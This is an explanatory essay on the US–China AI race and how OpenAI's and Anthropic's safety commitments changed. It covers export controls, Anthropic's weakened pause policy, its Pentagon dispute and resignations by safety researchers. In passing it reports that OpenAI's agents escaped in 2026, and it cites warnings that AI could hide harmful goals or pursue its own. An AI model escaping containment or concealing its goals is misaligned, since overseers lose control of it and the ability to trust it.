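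| What the estimate compares | Date | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and American models | January 2025 | 7–10 months behind | Amodei |
| Best models | May 2026 | At least several months behind | Anthropic |
| Best models | November 2026 | Up to 9 months behind | Ahmed |
| Computing power made in 2026, Huawei and Nvidia | May 2026 | 4% | Anthropic |
| Same | September 2026 | About 4% | Somala and Bye |
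| Chip performance, Huawei and Nvidia | September 2026 | About 4 years behind | Somala and Bye |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | November 2026 | About 7% | Cottier and Bye |

Chinese laboratories can use more computing capacity than Huawei supplies. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, each equivalent to roughly half to three-quarters of an H100, amount to about 0.75 to 1.1 million H100s. China rents about as much capacity abroad.

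Anthropic cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its rules. Scott Alexander's conversion from computing power to time would make that a lead of about 12 to 25 months, close to the one Anthropic wants by 2028. If smuggling, renting and copying explain why Chinese models are so close, the recent crackdown should widen the gap well beyond nine months during 2027. If the gap stays the same, Chinese researchers are making up for missing chips in some other way, and export controls delay China less than their supporters think.

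### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A government can want strong AI without racing to build superintelligence. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi Jinping told officials to "face up to the gap" in core technologies and seize the initiative in AI. Chhabra quotes this as proof that China means to overtake the United States. But Xi's main AI policy, "AI+", focuses on using AI in manufacturing, science and other sectors. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese leaders care far more about AI than any other technology, but do not assume it is heading towards AGI.

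Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that Liang is committed to it. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who let American labs struggle with alignment and security, then build on the results. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to develop slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. She suspects that people in each country imagine the kind of AI their country is best equipped to build, which in China's case means a country with many robots and few advanced chips.

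By late 2026 the evidence pointed somewhat more towards a race. The AI company Zhipu said it wanted its next model to be fully self-training. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down, but it shows that Party theorists have started to discuss the danger as well as the benefits. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

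This makes China a serious competitor in AI, but the case that its government is racing to superintelligence is weak. The difference matters because a fast follower would probably slow down if the United States did, while a country set on reaching superintelligence first would try to overtake. The evidence could also change quickly. Carnegie finds that Beijing loosens its control over AI companies whenever it feels behind. If the United States widened its lead, that could push Chinese leaders into the race that Washington fears.

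### How American policy looks from China

In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast, published a blog post about AI taking over his craft, in which he expected AI to match him within a year. He felt he had to join the "cruel arms race" because other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped working. American developers often give the same reason for continuing their work.

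Liu also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone. He said Anthropic controlling AGI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He cited this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which releases its models openly. Park (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, reported that the post drew more than 100,000 views in two days. Liu then said that he had not meant the post as an attack on Anthropic and that the views were his own.

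Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that readers in China's technology circles overwhelmingly agreed with him, and that a state-owned news outlet covered the post sympathetically. Zhang had earlier explained Amodei's thinking to a Chinese man who works closely with AI researchers. The man could hardly believe that the argument for export controls was simply that democracies should control a powerful technology. According to Zhang, analysts in Beijing look for a financial motive or a coordinated plot against China, and often miss how sincerely Americans believe what they say.

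Some American actions make the suspicion easy to understand. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in official documents. The Chinese commentator Mei (2026) took the change as a sign that the United States was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* describes how Chinese intellectuals had already contrasted DeepSeek's free models with America's "monopolistic" technology companies.

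In the 2013 race model, a leader has less room for precautions when its rival dreads losing. Engineers like Liu decide in practice how careful a Chinese laboratory is, and he regards an American victory much as Amodei regards a Chinese one. Liu does not make Chinese policy, though, and one popular post is weak evidence of what Xi thinks. Although the American government wrote the chip rules, Liu directed his anger at a company whose founders had left OpenAI over safety.

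## How the AI companies' strategies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both started from the idea that people who worry about advanced AI should build it themselves. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". A company that believes this has to keep up with its competitors, whatever it thinks of racing. The charter does not mention any country, but by 2025 both companies were telling the US government that democracies had to stay ahead of China.

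### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In 2018, OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to help any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It planned to settle the details case by case, and suggested as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

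OpenAI did not say who would judge whether another project was value-aligned, and the obvious judge was OpenAI itself, which had the most to lose. Two careful, evenly matched companies could also race each other to the end without either breaking a promise like OpenAI's.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI still cited the promise as a safeguard, along with a cap on what its shareholders could earn. The cap was meant to keep the company from risking a catastrophe for unlimited profit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. It also removed "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

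It is unclear whether the promise still applies. OpenAI left it out of the principles it published in April 2026, but in June the old charter was still on its website with the promise unchanged. The question now matters in practice because Kokotajlo's group forecasts that AI could roughly meet the charter's definition of AGI before 2028.

In April 2026 Altman proposed a different remedy. He wrote on his blog, according to Euronews, that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Sharing it might stop one company or country from dominating the rest, but it would not give anyone more time for precautions, which is what OpenAI had tried to secure in 2018.

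### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start another frontier company, adding a competitor to the race they were worried about. They justified this with the "race to the top", the theory that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practice. Amodei restated the theory in November 2026. In his account, other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Good practices also attract good staff, so rivals have to match them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

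He denies that the theory means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. It does require precautions to pay for part of their own cost, as Brundage suggested in his objection to the 2013 race model. Suppose that better recruits and more customers win back a share *b* of what precautions cost a team. Its score is then *c* − (1 − *b*)*s* instead of *c* − *s*. When no team knows any team's capability, the level of safety they all choose becomes

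*s* = μ/[*en*(1 − *b*)]

up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 1, winning back half the cost raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The formula also gives a rough test of whether Anthropic should exist. A sixth team makes a five-team race more dangerous unless its example lets every team win back more than a sixth of the cost of precautions.

Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company, but concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, though he thinks its record supports the strategy.

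Anthropic (2026) cites its safety policy as an example of other companies following its lead. It published the policy in September 2023, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring large developers to have such policies. Anthropic was not the only influence, because the British government was also asking companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Companies can also copy a written policy much more easily than a decision to hold back a product.

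### Arguing from competition with China

In July 2024 Altman wrote in the Washington Post about who would control the future of AI. He saw only two possibilities: either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits, or authoritarian governments would use AI to extend their power. He wanted better protection against theft, many more data centres and power plants, and clearer rules on exporting chips and AI systems. He also kept some of his earlier internationalism, suggesting a global body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and continued dialogue with China.

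Altman's position in the article is a large change from OpenAI's 2018 charter. He puts the most weight on which governments are in charge, whereas the charter committed OpenAI to helping a competitor that was careful enough, without specifying its nationality.

Both companies used the China argument again in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on AI policy, but they asked for different things. OpenAI wanted the federal government to protect companies from the growing number of state AI laws. It also wanted a guarantee that companies could train models on copyrighted material, and warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not. Publishers were already suing OpenAI over this practice, so it had a strong reason to want the guarantee even without Chinese competition.

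Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for government testing of models for national-security risks, tighter export controls on chips, and stronger security at AI laboratories. Government testing would have applied to Anthropic too. The company also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027.

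The companies may have changed their strategies partly because policymakers' priorities had changed. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that policymakers had come to prioritise competitiveness and economic growth, while discussion of safety had made little headway in the federal government. Anyone who wanted the federal government to adopt a policy in 2025, including safety rules, had a reason to present it as a way to beat China.

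### The promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, so a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. In the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, the duty to pause did not depend on what competitors did.

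Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The changes below affect when it would have to stop or how strictly it would have to protect its models. Most are from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps that commitment, but allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
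| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at the third safety level |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the general duty to pause with promises that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the definition of a dramatic speed-up in AI research |

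Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy clearly weakened its promise to pause on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide list by itself.

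Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The promise about being ahead makes the idea of using a lead for safety company policy. But the company promises to pause only for as long as it is ahead, however dangerous the model is. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or help double the pace of AI progress. Under the July revision, AI could speed up research a great deal without triggering the promise, as long as other factors slowed progress by as much.

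Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. More powerful models would also need some safeguards that no single company could provide. The RAND Corporation, for example, had judged that stopping the most skilled state attackers was not yet possible. Anthropic also argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

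One executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic did not mention China in its announcement or in the policy's introduction. Its closest competitors were American, so a larger American lead over China would not have removed the competitive pressure it described.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some of them now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Anthropic can reply that admitting a promise is unworkable is better than secretly planning to break it, or defining future safeguards so loosely that it could always comply. It says it rejected that last option. It also delayed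 training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, though no incident had forced it to. But a policy that only allows Anthropic to pause reassures its rivals less than one that requires it to, so it is less likely to persuade them to slow down as well.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that using AI to defend democracies had "existential importance". He also wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks.

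That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for AI. For example, Amodei said agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

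On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, or declare it essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater".

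Courts have split over the government's actions against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She noted that the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon official negotiating with it wrote that they were "very close" to an agreement. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law, as Press Rundown reported in *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought that weighing the risks of new technology was the Pentagon's job. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

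The Pentagon had a serious democratic argument. If democracies ought to control the most powerful AI, it is hard to explain why a private company, led by someone nobody elected, should decide how an elected government may use it. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman also said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and claimed only the right not to sell his product for those two purposes.

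The dispute weakens, but does not refute, the assumption that a democratic government can safely hold the lead. A government that wanted fewer limits on its use of AI tried to cut a critic off from much of its business. A court ruled against the government within six months, which a Chinese company could not expect, but another court largely deferred to the Pentagon on national security. Anthropic also could not technically enforce its restrictions or see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Once a government has a model on its own systems, the main protection is officials' and judges' willingness to uphold the law.

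In the earlier example, the net benefit of racing disappears once an equally bad dictatorship arises at home in a third of the cases where racing prevents a foreign one. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a moderate risk of abuse at home can reverse the conclusion.

Anthropic did not draw that conclusion and still called a democratic lead essential in its 2028 paper, three months after the government blacklisted it. Amodei had already argued in January for firm limits on what democracies may do with AI, and the dispute tested whether he would insist on them with his largest potential customer.

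### Conviction and interest

The companies' critics argue, more simply, that the companies invoke competition with China because doing so is profitable. Export controls keep chips scarce for Chinese developers, who offer cheap or free alternatives to American models. Anthropic does not sell chips to China, so the controls cost it little, while Nvidia, which would lose sales, opposes them. Each company's position on export controls matches its commercial interest, so Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence of conviction.

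The AI companies now have much more money at stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial share sale ever. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the company was still unprofitable and had committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion over the next 12 months. At that rate, about $35 billion would fall due during a six-month pause, more than two-fifths of what the share sale raised. Anthropic would still earn money from its existing products, but their sales might suffer if competitors kept releasing better ones. OpenAI plans its own share sale in 2027 at the earliest.

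However, both companies can point to beliefs they held before the money came. OpenAI argued in 2018 that it had to be at the frontier to make AI safe, and it wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Amodei's claim that he has long favoured an American lead is harder to reconcile with his 2017 warning about a race with China.

Anthropic also says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese ownership, and an executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Pentagon agreement was worth a similar amount, about a quarter of one percent of what Anthropic later raised from investors. But the blacklisting threatened far more than the agreement. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions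 or even billions of dollars. Amodei had known of the threat of blacklisting for two days when he refused, and his refusal is the best evidence that the company will sometimes put its principles ahead of its income.

Even so, good behaviour can be profitable. The race-to-the-top argument holds that responsible practices attract staff and customers, so evidence that Anthropic profited from a principled decision fits both explanations. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the six-week delay. A cynic could call the delay good marketing, while Amodei could say that the market had rewarded caution, as he predicted.

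Conviction explains Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms better than commercial interest does, because the likely losses were large and any gain in reputation was uncertain. Competitive pressure better explains why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, as the company largely acknowledges. Commercial interest best explains OpenAI's 2025 submission, which used competition with China to support requests that would have saved the company money anyway. People can also come to believe sincerely in arguments that benefit them, so the same person may act from both conviction and commercial interest.

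Cases in which principle and profit clearly conflict would provide better evidence. Private documents from before Anthropic had anything to sell could show whether its founders already wanted an American lead. If China offered a slowdown that inspectors could verify, a company that mainly feared Chinese dominance should welcome it even if its own growth slowed, while one that mainly wanted protection from Chinese competitors would look for reasons to refuse. OpenAI could show that it still means its 2018 promise by stating which projects would qualify for its help. If Anthropic ever has a highly capable model that no rival can soon match, outsiders could see whether it delays the model as it has promised.

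## Objections from inside the AI safety community

Some of the sharpest critics of the idea that democracies should lead in AI feared advanced AI as much as the idea's supporters did. They doubted that anyone could win such a race, that China was trying to win it, or that a leading company would ever slow down. The dispute spread to a much larger audience in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

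### A race to something nobody can control

Tegmark published *The AGI Entente Delusion* in October 2024, the same month Amodei proposed the entente. He called the contest a "suicide race" because, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, both sides would lose everything if either built a superintelligence that nobody could control. He expected this outcome because companies were closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. He wrote that most alignment work trained language models not to say bad things, when it should make them not want bad things. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

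Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse, arguing that even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner's AI is under control. Almost two years later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

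Tegmark wanted countries to build "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Companies would have to prove with numbers that a system was safe, as jet engine makers do by showing a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. AGI would stay on hold until someone met the standard. He thought the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty, and could then press other countries to follow.

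Readers of the forum version, *The Hopium Wars*, found this part less convincing than his attack on the entente. One objected that it amounted to "build AI safely" without explaining how. Another pointed out that a controllable assistant could still help someone write an uncontrollable AI. Tegmark replied that the standards would ban unrestricted assistants too. A third doubted that anyone could give firm numerical guarantees even for o1, which OpenAI had just released. That suggests the rule might have banned products already in use.

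The best reply to Tegmark's main argument is about dictatorship. A commenter guessed that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 5 to 25 percent. Tegmark answered that even with those numbers, building AGI without a convincing way to control it would be crazy. He argued that the United States and China could keep building stronger tools they could control, and that the threat of mutual destruction would deter each from trying to conquer the other. This plan works only if China also holds back. Another commenter asked what he would advise if China clearly refused, since the United States would then have to race or hope that China changed its mind.

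In December 2022, Katja Grace described three games in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In each, two players decide whether to build, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the suicide race, if either player builds, everyone loses their 10 units. In the third game, building has a 50 percent chance of causing disaster, and otherwise the game works like the arms race.

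| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 percent chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one | Builder 9, other −10 | Builder −11, other −10 | Builder −1, other −10 |
| Both | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |

Building is always the better choice in the arms race and never in the suicide race. In the last game, each player does best by making the same choice as the other.

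With the same payoffs, the type of game depends on *p*, the chance that building ends in disaster. If the rival holds back, building yields 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p* and holding back yields 0, so building is better only when *p* is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so building is better as long as *p* is below 90 percent.

These payoffs treat extinction as no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the lower threshold falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent. The upper threshold stays at 90 percent because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10 percent, which would put the world between the two thresholds, where each side should copy the other. On these assumptions, the right choice for the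 United States depends almost entirely on whether China is racing.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2023 Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, complained to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, about how its newsletter described China. The newsletter had said that "China" was preserving its access to chips by smuggling them, buying ones just under the legal limit and investing in its own chip industry. Sourbut asked who "China" was, since he doubted that any single body had done all these things for one purpose. He also thought that Google and Microsoft cared much more about each other's chips than about those of the Chinese company Alibaba. He feared that careless shorthand would lead people to think in terms of us and them and miss outcomes that were good for both countries.

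Other forum users defended the shorthand. They argued that a company's country matters because American companies pay American taxes, obey American law and in a conflict would supply the US government, not China's. Sourbut accepted that governments influence AI, but thought that in 2023 they mostly weren't directing its development.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who had co-written the 2018 warning about the language of racing, went further in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He wrote that the story of a US–China race for dominance had begun as a fiction and in important ways still was one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argued that nobody can race alone, and he found the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. He wrote that the real race to AGI was among mostly American companies.

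Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They also noted that in February 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, had launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors on a later paper, adds that Beijing had made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state AGI project would need.

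The article also describes who gained from the story. In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

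Ó hÉigeartaigh worried most that talk of a race would become self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, saw a small example at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The Trump administration had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark proves little, but it illustrates how race rhetoric in Washington could weaken advocates of restraint in Beijing.

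Supporters of a lead can reply that China's AI could be dangerous even if China is not racing. A fast follower that copies American models would still have powerful AI a few months later. The claim that the race is fiction was also weaker at the end of 2026 than in 2025, because Chinese companies were by then openly working towards AI that trains itself. Even so, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. It warns that China may feel compelled to try if the story of a race takes hold. American talk of a race probably matters less to Beijing than the chip controls, though the two are hard to separate because officials used the talk to justify the controls.

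### Slowing down as the option nobody examined

Grace's main complaint in 2022 was that people who feared extinction had hardly considered trying to slow AI down. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which they admitted was extremely ambitious, yet they thought it was hopeless to ask people not to build a dangerous one. She thought both ideas should be judged by the same standard. She had no firm view on whether to slow AI down, but thought the starting answer should be "probably" and not "of course not".

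She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or for ethical reasons, to show that restraint is ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have all avoided human cloning without a formal agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes.

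Few of these technologies promised a decisive military advantage, so they are weaker evidence about an arms race than about ordinary commerce. Grace replies that AI development may not be an arms race either. If AI is likely to kill its builders, they have no more reason to build it than to eat sand, and accurate information could achieve much of what a treaty would.

She also responded to the objections that Scott Alexander had collected earlier in 2022. One was that campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and its most careful companies, leaving AI to reckless companies elsewhere. Grace answered that the people who could act were not all American. She added that if only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Another objection was that asking for slower progress would betray friends who worked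 at AI companies. She replied that those friends didn't want to destroy the world, and that nobody had a right to endanger it.

Grace built a spreadsheet to test whether racing is worthwhile. In one surprising result, a careful player should work only on safety, even though doing so cuts its chance of winning from 50 percent to zero. Its rival races at full speed and takes no precautions, but gets half the benefit of the careful player's safety work. The scenario assumes that unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and that the rival would waste even an aligned AGI 5 percent of the time.

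A rough calculation shows that publishing safety research for Chinese laboratories to use could do more good than beating them. On a scale from 0 for doom to 100 for the best possible future, the expected score is about 84 if both sides race, because the winner has taken no precautions. If the careful player gives up the race, the score is about 88, because the rival's AGI is then only half as likely to be unaligned. This assumes that the rival uses the careful player's safety work. If less than about 18 percent of the benefit carried over, racing flat out would score higher.

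A harder objection for Grace is that slowing down too early may waste time. Safety work may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have realistic systems to study. Steady progress may also be safer than a long halt followed by a sudden jump. Amodei later used the argument about realistic systems against the 2023 pause letter. By 2026 he was treating the timing of a slowdown as an open question, which is roughly what Grace had asked for.

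Grace still thought the word "race" was doing harm. In April 2026, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026), she compared the companies to chess champions playing aggressively against one another. Anyone watching would assume they were in a tournament, but their effort does not prove that the prize is worth winning.

### Rivals at home

Other critics accepted that a lead could create time for safety work, but expected the leader to use that time to stay ahead of other American companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because they have too much to lose by falling behind. He did not single out Anthropic, but he thought it was partly luck that the company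 had not had an accident as severe as OpenAI's.

OpenAI's behaviour that summer fits his account. After its agents escaped, the company took steps to pause some training while it investigated. It then told reporters that on 28 August, less than six weeks after disclosing the escape, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports both facts and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public.

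Defenders of a lead usually answer that a law could slow every American company equally, so none would lose its place. That answer is sound, but the plan then depends on a government that preferred to win the race. On 4 September President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that the contest was between China and the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

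Anthropic's six-week training delay in November shows that a company can give up some time without a law requiring it, but the delay was much shorter than the six months Amodei and Aschenbrenner had talked about.

Companies could also slow down together. In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what made that so difficult when four of the people supposedly forced along by the race were themselves saying that AI posed a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Her question is a good one for chief executives, who can talk to each other directly, but it has less force for their employees and investors, who cannot commit a company to anything.

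### Money and talent

In 2025 Tegmark turned from the strategy to the people behind it and described two camps. Camp A wanted to "race to superintelligence safely" because it believed someone would build it anyway, while Camp B did not want to race at all. He used that year's statement against superintelligence to tell them apart. He invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. An employee of one top company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career.

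Tegmark thought Camp A tended to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B to prefer binding safety standards like those for medicines. Amodei does not fit this pattern, because he rejects a ban on superintelligence but has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release.

A user of the Effective Altruism Forum took the argument further and concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement's money, power and influence was in Camp A, which was why he had largely stopped thinking of himself as an effective altruist. Another user replied with a poll of forum readers. Of 39 votes, 13 percent were for never building AGI, 26 percent for some kind of pause now and 21 percent for a pause after a certain event or threshold. Only 5 percent were for speeding up AI in a safe American laboratory. The first user answered that no large donor and nobody from Open Philanthropy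 had voted. Both users could be right, since the movement's members do not decide where its donors' money goes.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its main donor invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also became the main funder of Transformer, which published the article on how Silicon Valley sold the race story. Tegmark's division into two camps describes the company heads well but the funders poorly, because Open Philanthropy has funded both camps.

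Grace observed in 2022 that many people in AI safety had gone to work on making AI more capable, and that some were running the companies that did so. They usually defended this by saying they could make those companies safer from within, but in 2026 several of them stopped believing it.

### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions" instead of carrying on because AI was "happening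 anyway".

Coxon had little to gain from exaggerating the danger to make AI products look powerful, as critics often suspect AI companies of doing. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

Two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed him within hours. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct" about what people at the company believed, though he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

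Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) wrote that the company heads' statements seemed almost coordinated, and warned that commercial and political interests, as well as fear, had shaped them. The timing suggests that the protest added pressure, but OpenAI's leaders had begun calling for a slower pace before Coxon resigned.

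By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to the trade site Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

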